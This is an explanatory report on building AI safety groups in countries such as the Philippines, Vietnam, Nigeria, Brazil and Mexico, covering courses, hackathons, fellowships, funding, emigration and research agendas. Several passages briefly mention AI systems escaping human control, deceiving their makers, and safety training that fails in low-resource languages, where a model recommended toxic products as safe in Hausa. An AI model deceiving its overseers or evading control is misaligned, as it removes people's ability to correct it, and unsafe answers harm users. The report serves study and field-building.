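# Building AI safety communities in lower-resource countries: local groups, research links, careers and funding

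## What a national AI safety group is and what it lacks at the start

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. The term covers two different worries. One is catastrophe, such as an AI system that people can no longer control or one that helps somebody build a biological weapon. The other is harm that AI systems already do, for example through biased hiring tools or fake election videos. Many people in the field mean only the first. *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, the front page of the widely used listings site AISafety.com, describes the site's focus as "preventing human extinction from AI". Groups in Africa, Asia and Latin America often mean both. *Intro to AI Safety Talk*, an event notice from AI Safety Diliman, a new organisation at the University of the Philippines, gives the examples of hiring algorithms, election deepfakes and content moderation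 that misreads the local context.

The most capable AI models come from a few companies called frontier laboratories, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies, the independent groups that study their models and most senior safety researchers are concentrated around the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory last updated on 30 March 2026, lists shared workspaces in both areas. Berkeley has FAR.Labs, an office and event space. London has the London Initiative for Safe AI, where research organisations, training programmes and independent researchers share a building, so someone who works there can meet a future supervisor or employer over lunch.

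A national AI safety group tries to supply a little of this in a country that has almost none. Such groups start small. The Hanoi AI Safety Network, for example, began in February 2024 with two people reading papers together. They recruited students from other universities in the city for Sunday sessions of three or four hours, ran two rounds of an introductory course and entered hackathons, which are research competitions lasting a few days. The network also offered its members books, computing time for experiments and pointers to jobs.

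In a review of its first year, the Hanoi AI Safety Network counted 21 graduates of the course, eight hackathon projects and four people doing research with Apart Research, which organises hackathons worldwide. These are the network's own figures, and nobody knows how many of those people would have found the field without it. By then the organiser, Hieu Minh Nguyen, was leaving for a research fellowship. The network had money to continue and was looking for a new leader.

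"National group" is a loose label. Some of these groups are student clubs, each at a single university, like those that Alignment Ecosystem Development lists at Nsukka, Lagos and Zaria in Nigeria. AI Safety South Africa has a shared workspace in Cape Town and runs courses there. WhiteBox Research in Manila set out to train people in one technical subject, mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network).

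### From a first course to a job

Most people enter the field through an introductory course, where they read set texts and discuss them in a small group every week. Local organisers seldom have to write the material. In the second half of 2025, AI Safety Collab, a programme for local groups, offered an eight-week course with an optional four-week project. It also supplied templates, facilitator training and some of the publicity. Organisers could choose a technical track, which follows the textbook AI Safety Atlas, or a governance track from the training organisation BlueDot Impact. By the programme's own count, 63% of participants in earlier rounds finished.

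The course is the easiest step toward a job to reproduce far from London. It takes a room, someone a few weeks ahead in the reading, and a little money, but there are hardly any local donors for this kind of work. AI Safety Nepal was planning the country's first such course, with groups of five meeting over five weeks. At one point it was still $8,118 short of its goal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly. AI Safety Nigeria asked for $2,500 on the same site for *Learn & Launch*, a monthly training and mentoring series, and had raised nothing four weeks before the deadline in February 2026.

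After the course, participants often do their first project at a hackathon. Teams have a weekend to build a tool, test a model or write policy research, and judges pick a winner. *Global South AIS Hackathon*, AnToàn.AI's invitation to a host site in Hanoi, promised computing credits, expert feedback and a chance at $1,000. Hackathons are also a cheap way to find talent. Apart Research reports that METR, which measures what AI systems can do, used the format to commission hundreds of test tasks and find people worth hiring.

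A team in Berkeley can ask a senior researcher whether its weekend idea deserves three more months of work, but teams in most of the countries this report covers have nobody to ask. They also run short of computing power at about this point, because credits for a weekend project don't cover a serious experiment. For comparison, *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open*, a call from the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH), offers each project up to $30,000 worth of computing power.

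That call is for the next step, a fellowship, which is a fixed term of research under a mentor, usually with pay. The Singapore programme, scheduled for 21 September to 4 December 2026, offered 5,000 Singapore dollars a month, housing, travel and weekly advice from a mentor. Frontier laboratories have begun to run their own fellowships, and OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot for outside researchers from September 2026 to February 2027. Places are scarce. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a three-month programme in Cape Town that took ten fellows, about one in every hundred applicants. That implies about a thousand applications, though we can't tell from this how many came from people ready to do the work.

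The mentors in Cape Town came from Google DeepMind, the University of Toronto, MIT and similar places. A group without such connections has to search for mentors. WhiteBox's co-founder, Brian Tan, posted regular updates for its donors. Before the first cohort, the founders were confident they could teach the material themselves, but expected to need help once their students began research. In spring 2024 Tan was still looking for two to four outside mentors, who would each meet with one or two fellows by video call for about 45 minutes a week. This is a modest request, and a group in London could probably have found the mentors in its own building.

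Pivotal Research, which runs a fellowship in London, says the employers its alumni have joined include the research institute GovAI, the British government's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Cooperative AI Foundation. All five are based in Britain or the United States. For a Kenyan or a Filipino, the last step, getting a job, therefore tends to require a visa or an employer willing to hire remotely.

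Around 2020, Brian Tan, a co-founder of the Philippines' national effective altruism group, drafted career advice on AI safety for Filipinos. At first he decided against recommending the field, because he thought it required a computer science doctorate from a top university abroad and he had never heard of a Filipino who had one. Then he found three on LinkedIn who had one or were working on one, and he softened the advice to say that a select few could do it. Ryan Carey, a researcher who replied, thought people could contribute from elsewhere but would find it hard without collaborators or a professorship. He also noted that a British or American degree makes it easier to get a work visa later.

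Fellowships have since opened a shorter path than the doctorate, but distance is still an obstacle. A commenter on WhiteBox's funding page saw value in a trip to Berkeley, and the founders replied that many potential researchers in Southeast Asia would find the trip expensive or difficult. AI Safety Hub Nigeria's *Building Africa's Pipeline Into Global AI Safety* lists, as one of its aims, bringing foreign training camps to Nigeria so that nobody has to travel for them.

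A new national AI safety group is short of people and money. It usually also lacks evidence on how AI affects people locally and platforms for testing models, both of which Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* counts as part of capacity. If the group's members want to know how often a lending app wrongly turns down Nigerian borrowers, they may have to collect the data themselves.

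### Lower-resource does not mean low-income

In this report, a lower-resource country is one with little funding, few senior experts and few jobs in AI safety. National income is a rough and sometimes misleading guide to this. Organisers have also used the term more narrowly, to mean a developing country with practically no AI safety field.

The World Bank classes Chile as a high-income country. Chile has a national AI centre, which coordinates LatamGPT, an open language model for the region. It also has an AI safety group at the Pontifical Catholic University, which Alignment Ecosystem Development listed as active in March 2026. But it lacks a body of senior safety researchers and organisations that would hire the students once they graduate. A graduate in Santiago who wants to work on catastrophic risk therefore faces much the same choice as one in Manila, though a Chilean passport makes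 it easier to travel. Chile arguably fails the first half of the narrower definition but meets the second. The second half seems more useful because it bears on what an organiser has to build.

India is far poorer per head than Chile, but it has a huge software industry and several AI safety groups, and 81 people had signed up for a single hackathon site in Bengaluru. The phrase "practically no existing field" no longer fits Buenos Aires well either, since the AI Safety Hub there runs courses, reading clubs and research. A country can have this much activity and still offer very few AI safety jobs.

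### From effective altruism groups to regional networks

Many of the early groups grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. EA Philippines began in 2018, and AI safety was one of its several interests. Besides Tan's career research, the group worked on local poverty, farm animals and mental health.

In 2022 money was easy to get and funders would pay for experiments. Condor Camp, which looked for Brazilian students who might work on catastrophic risks, dates from this period. Organisers mostly presented AI as one of several threats to future generations, which was an awkward pitch in countries that already had many urgent problems.

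The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders were among EA's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022, and several projects froze or closed. ChatGPT came out the same month. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. By then, an organiser in São Paulo or Delhi no longer had to explain why anyone would worry about AI.

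More specialised organisations followed. WhiteBox Research started in August 2023 and the Hanoi network in February 2024. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit focused on policy, also started in 2024, and a year later it published *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) with the Brookings Institution. AI Safety Hub Nigeria began in 2025. The pool of people remained small, so the same people were involved in more than one project. Kyle Reynoso, who spoke at AI Safety Diliman's introductory talk, had designed the curriculum at WhiteBox. Another speaker, the group's president Lexley Villasis, had done outreach for a Condor camp in Singapore.

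The funders also changed. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, handed its funding of most university AI safety groups to Kairos, a non-profit that specialises in supporting them. Governments became funders in November 2025, when the University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance opened a research hub with Canadian and British public money, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025).

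The widest joint effort so far was a hackathon that Apart Research and local partners held across three continents on 19–21 June 2026. Invitations went out for New Delhi (from Secure AI Futures Lab), Bengaluru (Electric Sheep and Apart Research), Cape Town (AI Safety South Africa), Lusaka (Apart Research) and Hanoi, nearly all under the title *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*. AI Safety México ran simultaneous sites in Mérida and Guadalajara to reach people who would have been left out of an event in only one city.

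New groups keep appearing. UP Intelligent Systems Center's *Making the case for working on AI safety and governance*, an invitation to a webinar on 26 August 2026, introduces the speaker as a co-founder of Safe AI Philippines. Many other groups have almost no public presence. Alignment Ecosystem Development lists at least ten groups in India, Nigeria and Vietnam, and six of those ten have no website.

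That makes it hard to say which groups are still active. The dated evidence for the groups below stops at August 2026, so none of them is confirmed as active at the end of the year. A listing is also weaker evidence of activity than an event. AI Safety Diliman's entry is based on a demonstration day that Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance at AI Safety Diliman* (2026) announced three days before it was due to take place.

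| Organisation | Country | Founding year | Main activity | Latest sign of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhiteBox Research | Philippines | 2023 | Part-time interpretability fellowship | Unclear; Tan's last updates are over a year old |
| AI Safety Diliman | Philippines | Unconfirmed | Talks and governance projects | May 2026, Manila Bulletin |
| Hanoi AI Safety Network | Vietnam | 2024 | Introductory courses, hackathons | March 2026, "active" in Alignment Ecosystem Development |
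| AnToàn.AI (AI Safety Vietnam) | Vietnam | Unconfirmed | Exchange among students and experts | June 2026, *Global South AIS Hackathon* |
| Safety & Alignment Research India | India | Unconfirmed | Technical research community | March 2026, "very active" in Alignment Ecosystem Development |
| AI Safety Asia | Regional | 2024 | Policy research | August 2025, report by Chua and colleagues |
| AI Safety Hub Nigeria | Nigeria | 2025 | Four-week online course, campus hubs | 2026, undated website of AI Safety Hub Nigeria |
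| AI Safety South Africa | South Africa | Unconfirmed | Courses, shared workspace, fellowship | June 2026, hackathon notice by AI Safety South Africa |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | South Africa | 2025 | University research | November 2025, launch notice by AI4D |
| Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub | Argentina | Unconfirmed | Courses, reading clubs, student research | March 2026, "very active" in Alignment Ecosystem Development |
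| AI Safety México | Mexico | Unconfirmed | Hackathon sites in two cities | August 2026, account by AI Safety México |
| AI Safety Colombia | Colombia | Unconfirmed | Training and public awareness | March 2026, "very active" in Alignment Ecosystem Development |

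## Moving people to the established centres or training them at home

When Hieu Minh Nguyen left the Hanoi AI Safety Network for a research fellowship, the network had to look for a new leader. Any group that teaches well will eventually face this problem, because its best graduates want a mentor and then a paid job, and will mostly find both abroad. The group can treat these departures as its goal and help people with applications and introductions, or it can spend its money on providing mentors and paid jobs at home so that fewer people have to leave.

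### The case for moving people

A new researcher needs someone who can say early on that an idea won't work. People who can do this have little time, and they give most of it to those nearby. In the *AI Futures Project* stream of MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers, the mentor works in the Bay Area, strongly prefers Berkeley, and offers each fellow more than two hours of individual meetings a week. By comparison, WhiteBox in Manila was asking its outside mentors for 45 minutes.

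Being in London or Berkeley also helps people who want to start an organisation. *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, a call for Pivotal's fellowship, mentions former fellows who founded safety organisations such as PRISM Evals and Catalyze Impact. They would presumably have struggled more to find co-founders in a city with a dozen people in the field.

Rio de Janeiro was roughly that sort of city in 2024. In *1 year update on impactRIO*, the director of a student group there could list only about five Brazilians who did AI safety research full time. Members couldn't find an adviser at their university who worked on the subject. The group's facilitators had learned to moderate discussions, so they struggled with the technical sessions and wanted more guest experts.

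Training people at home can also cost more per researcher. A local programme has to pay its organisers and rent rooms however many researchers it produces, so if most participants go back to ordinary software jobs, each researcher it does produce has cost a lot. An established fellowship already has staff and mentors, so one more fellow from Nairobi costs mainly a stipend, a flight and a visa application. But fellowship places are scarce, and unless the programme grows, that fellow takes a place somebody else would have had. The field then gains only the difference between what the two would have contributed.

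How convincing people find the case for moving also depends on what they want from AI safety. Someone worried mainly about catastrophe may not care where a researcher lives, because a test that catches a dangerous model before release protects people in Manila as well as London. Location matters a good deal to someone worried about lending apps in Nigeria, because that work needs people who know the country.

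### The case for training at home

Moving is only possible for people who can get a visa, live with some months of uncertainty and leave their families. A graduate who helps to pay her parents' rent can't easily give up a salary for a nine-week fellowship that may not lead to further work. These constraints have little to do with research ability, so a field that recruits only people who can move will miss some good researchers.

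It may also miss people because nobody has looked for them. Renan Araujo, who later ran talent searches in Brazil, argued this about effective altruism before most current AI safety groups existed. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main community-building organisation, concentrated on leading universities in rich countries. Araujo thought developing countries had "a huge amount of untapped talent" and that organisations closer to them in language and culture would reach it more easily.

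Talent that is "untapped" for AI safety may already have support from other programmes. According to *1 year update on impactRIO*, at least two schemes already paid for gifted students to live in Rio, many of them medallists from science olympiads. But before the group started, its founders knew of no other student at their university who had heard of AI safety. The director could list dozens of talented people already studying or researching AI modelling and capabilities (making AI systems more powerful), but they were hard to win over to safety without a clear route into it. A local group could change what such students work on without requiring them to move.

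People who stay can also teach. Two Brazilian alumni of Condor Camp wrote a handbook on mechanistic interpretability and got a class on it started at their university in Rio. They probably could not have done this from London. Leo Hyams of AI Safety South Africa had a similar local benefit in mind when he told the Cooperative AI Foundation that its Cape Town fellowship would come to be seen as a seminal moment for the city's AI safety community.

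### The exchange over the first WhiteBox grant

In 2023 the founders of WhiteBox Research made these arguments to donors in a Manifund application, *1.9 FTE for 9 months to pilot a training program in Manila*, which asked for $73,460. (FTE stands for full-time equivalent; three people would share the 1.9 jobs.) They planned to train 10 to 15 people in mechanistic interpretability and, in the long run, to build a hub in Southeast Asia that would complement London and the Bay Area. They also hoped to attract some foreign researchers to Manila, which had cheap flats, English speakers and relaxed visa rules, and where a grant would last longer.

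In a hurried reply, Gaurav Yadav, who had spent about a year building communities, said he expected the team to carry out its plans and thought another hub might be useful. But he didn't know how to reconcile that with the idea that people who want to work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) might gain more from visiting Berkeley.

Yadav's other large worry was mentorship. Only one team member seemed to have formal experience in interpretability, and one person would struggle to mentor 10 or 15 others. He thought that without more experienced people around, the students might settle into poor strategies before anyone noticed the problems. He was also about 60% sure that interpretability was already slightly saturated, whereas the founders had called their chosen problems highly neglected.

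Clark Urzo wrote most of the founders' answer. They agreed that Berkeley was worth a visit for anyone with the means, but pointed out that many people in Southeast Asia couldn't easily get there. This doesn't fully answer Yadav's point, which was about people who could choose between Berkeley and Manila. Both sides may well have been right, since they had different people in mind. A donor would have wanted to know how many of the 10 to 15 trainees could realistically have gone to Berkeley, but nobody in the exchange gave a number.

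The founders conceded more about mentorship. They weren't worried about the training phase, because Urzo had taught classes of more than 40. But in the research phase, students would get most of their advice from Urzo and his co-founder Kriz Tahimic, who would consult an outside adviser.

That advice is second-hand, and experience with large classes does little to improve it. A research student needs someone who can tell after two weeks that the experiment is going nowhere, whereas a class needs clear explanations and good exercises. The founders also defended their plan for short research sprints, arguing that moving quickly exposes mistakes and dead ends sooner, but this works only if someone there recognises a dead end. This part of Yadav's criticism has held up, since within a year Tahimic had left the team and WhiteBox was still looking for outside mentors.

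Araujo was a regranter, meaning that a funder let him distribute a budget on his own judgement. He gave WhiteBox $12,000 and encouraged others to add at least $23,000, although he shared most of the doubts. He worried about mentors, about the founders' inexperience and about training people who would end up in capabilities research. He also acknowledged that spending on talent around the existing hubs might be more cost-effective.

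Araujo answered that this last objection applies to every project outside the hubs, and that the field had hardly tried any. A trial in Manila would at least show whether there were easy gains among talented people who couldn't get to the main hubs because of visas or similar barriers. Southeast Asia had a large population, and he knew of no other group doing this there. He also thought the founders were organised enough to learn by running the programme, so that they could one day guide others.

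This seems a good argument for a first grant of $12,000 but a weaker one for the tenth, because someone should know the answer by then. It also holds only if programmes publish what happened to their participants, including those who dropped out.

Judging by WhiteBox's own goals, the choice seems less stark than the exchange suggests. The application aimed to produce at least three people capable of serious research, and its example of success was a place at MATS. A later target was for at least one fellow in the first cohort to get a full-time research fellowship that they would not otherwise have reached. So a programme meant to build a hub in Manila would have counted a fellow's move to Berkeley as a success. This is sensible, since selection by outsiders is about the best quality check available to a new group, but it means that training at home is often the first step towards moving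 abroad.

### Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship

Condor Camp tried to give students some of the benefit of the established centres in a week. Its third edition, in February 2024, took Brazilian students to Mexico City. *Condor Camp*, a report from the Brazilian university Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), describes masterclasses on technical safety and governance, career panels and hours when students could question the visiting experts. Each participant also worked on a project proposal to complete after going home. Seven of the 17 places for Brazilians went to students from a single school, FGV's school of applied mathematics, and all seven already held scholarships.

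Condor Camp followed up its second camp after twelve months and its third after six, and 70% of participants answered. Its 2024 funding application, *AI Safety Camp South Africa*, reports that 4% of participants held AI safety positions, 23% had done some AI safety research and 25% were working on community building. About a third had shifted towards careers in the field. The application gives no headcounts, but if all the camps were about as large as the third, 4% is one or two people. The 30% who didn't answer had probably done less than those who did.

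In November 2024 the team ran a camp for 24 people in South Africa. It cost $61,004, or about $2,540 per person, with well over half spent on the venue and catering. A third of the participants later applied for entry-level positions. All of these applicants passed the first screening, and 8% of the group (about two people) reached later stages. Another 8% helped with evaluations for Britain's AI Security Institute through the partner organisation in Cape Town.

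More of them started something locally. Six participants were setting up AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch, which Condor Camp says were the first at either university. In the camp's surveys, the number of participants who named lack of knowledge as a barrier to entering the field fell from 15 to eight over the week, while the number who named lack of funding rose from five to ten, perhaps because they had learned how few people in the field would pay them.

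The AI Futures Fellowship brought the researchers to Mexico instead. *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* describes an eight-week programme in January and February 2024 at the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México, a private university in Mexico City. Each fellow agreed on a project with a mentor, who would give about an hour a week and receive $1,000. Mentors could work remotely, but the organisers preferred them to come. Most fellows would write a research report on a problem in technical safety or governance.

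To fill the office, *Visit Mexico City in January and February* offered visiting safety researchers a free desk and weekday lunches for up to two months, but by default it did not cover flights or accommodation. A student in Mexico City might have had the kind of lunch conversation that is routine in London. But the visitors would go home in March, and because the fellowship accepted applicants from anywhere in the world, it could meet its own goals without training many Mexicans.

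Both programmes have since closed, and neither team seems to have explained why in public. Both had funding for at least part of their run. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2023) and *Condor Camp* (2024) record grants of $301,197 and $652,465, and Open Philanthropy also recommended $390,155 for the programme at ITAM. One of Condor's organisers left before the South African camp, and local partners then took on more of the work, but that departure alone doesn't explain the closure. The AI Futures Fellowship also doesn't appear to have published its results. If Araujo was right that experiments outside the hubs are valuable largely for the information they produce, much of the value of this one has been lost.

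### Whether the best people would have left anyway

A camp or course with impressive alumni still adds little if the strongest students in Brazil or the Philippines would reach Berkeley with or without a local group. When Condor asked about this after the latest Brazilian camp, 82% of respondents said they would have been unlikely or very unlikely to achieve similar outcomes without it.

The organisers deserve credit for asking participants what they would have done otherwise, but the answers are weak evidence. People who have just spent a free week with friendly experts are inclined to be generous, and few people know what they would have done otherwise. Condor Camp had a better safeguard in its selection, which favoured students who were new to AI safety and so were at least not about to enter the field anyway.

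How these programmes recruit suggests the opposite. WhiteBox planned to recruit mathematics olympiad participants and graduates of the country's top science schools, and its first cohort included a silver medallist from the International Olympiad in Informatics. Condor took seven scholarship holders from one elite school. Foreign universities and technology companies are most likely to want young people like these, so a fair number of them could probably have left the country.

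However, people who leave don't necessarily go on to work on AI safety. A medallist who gets to California without ever meeting a safety group may well end up making AI systems more powerful, as some of the best students in Rio were already trying to do. A local group would help by steering such people towards safety work. For a good student without medals or a scholarship, the group might be the only way into the field. A programme that recruits mainly medallists is therefore betting on changing what people work on, whatever its founders say about people who can't travel.

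Moving someone to the Bay Area carries a similar risk, because the companies that hire for capabilities research are there too. WhiteBox said it would not support trainees who wanted non-safety roles at a leading AI company, but a small group in Manila cannot enforce this once someone has moved.

Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Eleven members of the Rio group applied to Condor Camp and five got in. WhiteBox Research had 53 applicants for 13 places, and some of those it turned down knew more machine learning than those it accepted. Organisers could write to all applicants two years later and compare those who just got in with those who just missed. If the two groups had done equally well, the programme probably made little difference.

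### Visas

Nobody seems to have published how often consulates turn down people whom an AI safety programme has accepted. National refusal rates don't measure this, because they mix students with tourists and leave out everyone who expects a refusal and never applies. A permit for a nine-week fellowship is also different from one for a permanent job, so someone might get the first but not the second.

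Until fellowships count the accepted applicants who couldn't come, the visa argument rests on testimony like Araujo's. His deserves some weight, since he had spent a year and a half looking for talent in Brazil. But it shows only that the problem exists, and a funder choosing between a travel fund and a local course needs to know how common it is. If one accepted fellow in twenty fails to get a visa, a lawyer and an earlier start on the paperwork may be enough, but if it is one in three, the case for programmes at home becomes much stronger.

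Participants may still need visas when an event is held in a lower-resource country. Condor Camp's accounts for the week in South Africa, for example, include payments to visa agents. Only online courses and courses for people who already live nearby avoid the need for visas altogether.

### A year in Manila and a year in London or Berkeley

In a 2023 sales pitch, the founders of WhiteBox Research put the rent of a furnished one-bedroom flat in Manila at $250 to $400 a month, or $3,000 to $4,800 a year. A flat of the same size in London or Berkeley would cost $24,000 a year, assuming a round figure of $2,000 a month. On those numbers, a researcher in Manila would save $19,200 to $21,000 a year on rent alone.

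A training programme can still be expensive where housing is cheap. WhiteBox asked for $73,460 to fund 1.9 full-time jobs for nine months, or roughly $52,000 per full-time year, including running costs. The cost per capable researcher would be about $24,500 if the programme produced the three it aimed for, and $73,460 if it produced only one.

Sending a promising Filipino to Berkeley for a year, at about $20,000 in extra rent, might cost less than finding and training one in Manila. But that figure understates the cost of Berkeley because it excludes flights, more expensive food, and pay for the fellowship's staff and mentors. The comparison also assumes that a promising person has already been found, when finding such people was a large part of what WhiteBox wanted the money for.

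The saving matters more after training. Someone who works in Manila rather than Berkeley for five years saves about $100,000 in rent, enough to fund a good deal more research. Low living costs are therefore a fairly good argument for employing researchers at home, but a weaker one for running the first course there. Unfortunately, these countries lack employers most of all.

### What emigration does to the country people leave

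Economists have studied a broader version of this question for decades. *Brain drain or brain gain?*, a review in *Science* by Batista, Han and colleagues (2025), puts emigration rates at 10 to 50% for highly skilled people such as scientists, engineers and doctors from many lower-income and smaller countries. This is usually called brain drain. David McKenzie, who co-wrote the review, complains in the World Bank's *How does high-skilled emigration affect countries of origin?* that much of the debate has relied on anecdotes, theory and mere correlations.

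The review draws on dozens of studies that address the problem with comparing Condor's alumni with other Brazilian students, which is that people who emigrate differ from those who stay. As UC San Diego's *Brain Drain?* explains, these studies use events such as sudden changes in visa policy or international lotteries, in which a foreign government or chance decides who gets to leave. Researchers can then compare the people and economies affected with similar ones that were not.

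The Ford School of Public Policy's *Brain drain or brain gain?* (2025) finds that the chance to emigrate can increase the number of educated people in a country. When a qualification offers a way abroad, more people study for it, and many of them stay. If a hundred extra students take up engineering in the hope of a foreign job and forty get one, the country has sixty more engineers than before. Some emigrants also come back, and others send money that pays for schooling or starts a business. LISER's *Brain drain or brain gain* (2025), a policy brief from a research institute in Luxembourg, adds that skilled people abroad can bring foreign investment and trade to their home countries.

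These results should make organisers less worried that helping people leave will harm their country, but they may not show that emigration helps to build an AI safety community. An engineer who trains for a job abroad and doesn't get it can work for a local firm, but somebody in Lusaka who has spent a year on interpretability and didn't get into MATS has no local safety employer to turn to. Zambia may still benefit from gaining a good programmer, but that person may not go on to work with the local AI safety group.

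The general effects also take time, because schools have to expand and emigrants need years to become senior enough to send business home. An organiser who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years can't wait that long. Economists also still disagree about brain drain. *International Migration* (Yang, Batista and colleagues, 2026), a later literature review by several of the same people, describes it as one of the most contentious debates in their subject.

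*Integration between the knowledge diaspora and their country of origin*, a study of Argentina's researchers abroad, lists schemes for exchange, for keeping in touch and for bringing people back, which have had varying success. *Engaging the Guatemala Scientific Diaspora* notes that scientists emigrate mainly for better research facilities and careers. If the same is true of AI safety researchers, few will return to a city without jobs just because they miss it, so a group that wants them back has to find them an income first.

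Emigrants can help from abroad more easily than they can move home. Scientists can supervise or collaborate remotely, which is why researchers writing about Guatemala now use the term "brain circulation". There are only scattered examples in AI safety. According to FGV, two participants from earlier Condor camps returned to the third as a mentor and a facilitator, though it is unclear from the report whether either had emigrated. The University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *Brain drain or brain gain?* quotes a call for pilot projects that would build training infrastructure, make return easier and get more benefit from migrants abroad. An AI safety group could run a very small pilot by asking each person it helps move abroad to spend 45 minutes a week with a student at home, the same commitment WhiteBox was asking of strangers.

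## Adopting the existing research agenda or setting one in the region

A student in Manila who gets 45 minutes a week with a researcher in Berkeley will probably work on whatever that researcher works on. This is fine for a first project. After a few years, though, the student's local group may have taken its whole research agenda from Berkeley without deciding to, and people disagree strongly about whether a group should adopt an outside agenda.

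### Working on the same problems as everyone else

Someone who fears that advanced AI will escape human control has little reason to want a research agenda specific to the Philippines. A few companies build the most capable models, a disaster would cross borders, and a good way of detecting when a model is lying would be as useful in Nairobi as in London. On this view, a group anywhere should ask which problems matter most and which of them its members could make progress on. Members of the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, for example, have studied how to supervise AI systems by having them debate each other and whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning, both of which researchers at the frontier laboratories also work on.

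Adopting the existing agenda is also easier for students. Courses and textbooks already exist, mentors know the subject, and reviewers for a fellowship in London can judge an application about a problem they recognise.

But a newcomer in Manila then competes with people who have far more computing power and hear about results months before publication. Gaurav Yadav raised a related worry when he suggested to WhiteBox's founders that interpretability was already slightly saturated. The people who drew up the list of important problems also live in a few cities and mostly use AI in English, so they may miss failures that a Nigerian user would soon run into.

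### Harms that are already happening

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the focus on catastrophe itself. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) set out part of the case in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published in March 2023, days after the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause. They called the letter's risks hypothetical and traced them to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, which they described as a dangerous ideology that ignores the harm AI systems do today.

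Their examples were AI companies exploiting workers and taking data without permission, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. They wanted regulation that makes companies disclose their training data and holds them accountable for what their products do. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants facing automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks for synthetic media, but thought the talk of powerful digital minds had drawn attention away from them.

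Gebru and Torres later extended the criticism to a bundle of ideologies that includes effective altruism and longtermism, for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL. Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* transcribes an event where they discussed it. The summary of their paper in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces much of the drive to build human-level AI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They argue that the movement retains discriminatory attitudes from that tradition and that its members use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

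If they are right, a safety group that grew out of EA Philippines is importing the outlook of the people causing the harm, which is a bigger problem than a badly chosen topic. But it is hard to draw that conclusion from the history alone. An engineer in Lagos can worry about losing control of AI systems without holding any view about digital people or space colonies, and where an idea came from doesn't determine whether the danger is real. The history does give her a good reason to ask who chose the reading list for her introductory course.

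The claim about attention is easier to test. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities. People who had read dramatic warnings about AI still worried a great deal about its current problems. In the University of Zurich's account of the study, published in 2025, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones.

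This is decent evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that talk of apocalypse makes the public forget about biased software. But although people can easily worry about both problems, grant money and organisers' time used for one aren't available for the other. We also can't infer much from the experiments about Kenya or Brazil.

For national groups, the complaint about money is probably the weaker one. A donor who cares only about catastrophic risk and turns down a course in Manila will most likely fund another course on catastrophic risk instead, so the money still won't reach content moderators in Nairobi. Staff time is a more serious concern. If only six people in a city can test a language model properly and all six study how a future system might deceive its makers, nobody is left to check the local clinic's chatbot.

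Some worries about the future also resemble worries about the present. In one version of the catastrophic argument, people lose influence over the economy and the state slowly, without a sudden takeover, as machines make their participation unnecessary. This should sound familiar to people in countries that have long depended on foreign companies for essential technology. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) raises concerns about this kind of dependence and mentions Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres. A researcher in Accra could study who would be able to switch such systems off, which should be useful both to people focused on present harms and to those focused on future ones.

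### Reworking what arrives from abroad

Supporters of a third view want to adapt the frontier laboratories' methods to the region and produce results that the laboratories need. In Latin America this view is known as *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism, a term that Brazilian modernists of the 1920s used for their attitude to European art. They proposed to eat it and turn it into something of their own, rather than imitate or reject it.

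Segun and colleagues, most of whom work at African institutions, take a similar position. They include existential risks in AI safety, alongside ethical, economic and environmental ones, and say the risks of frontier models are universal, though their effects are unequal. But they fear that powerful governments that concentrate on the technical side will overlook social and economic damage, to which African countries are more exposed. They give the example of Kenya's 2022 elections, when altered audio clips and social media bots spread false stories and worsened ethnic tensions.

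"Rework the agenda" can easily become an empty slogan. To fit this third view, a project has to need people from the region and find something the laboratories didn't know. Translating an English test into Swahili hardly counts, and a study that matters only to one ministry in one country will not change what the laboratories in San Francisco do. Work on whether safeguards hold in other languages is the best candidate for meeting both conditions.

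### Safeguards outside English

Companies make a chatbot safe partly by training it to refuse harmful requests and partly by filtering its inputs and outputs. Most of this work happens in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that the gap between English and other languages was growing.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a later review by a mostly African team, reached a similar conclusion about the models themselves. The review selected 50 papers from about 1,500 and found that safety training in English does not carry over reliably to languages with little digital text. In one of the studies, a model answering in Hausa recommended toxic local products as safe for people. African languages also had fewer safety tests than the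 languages of other multilingual regions.

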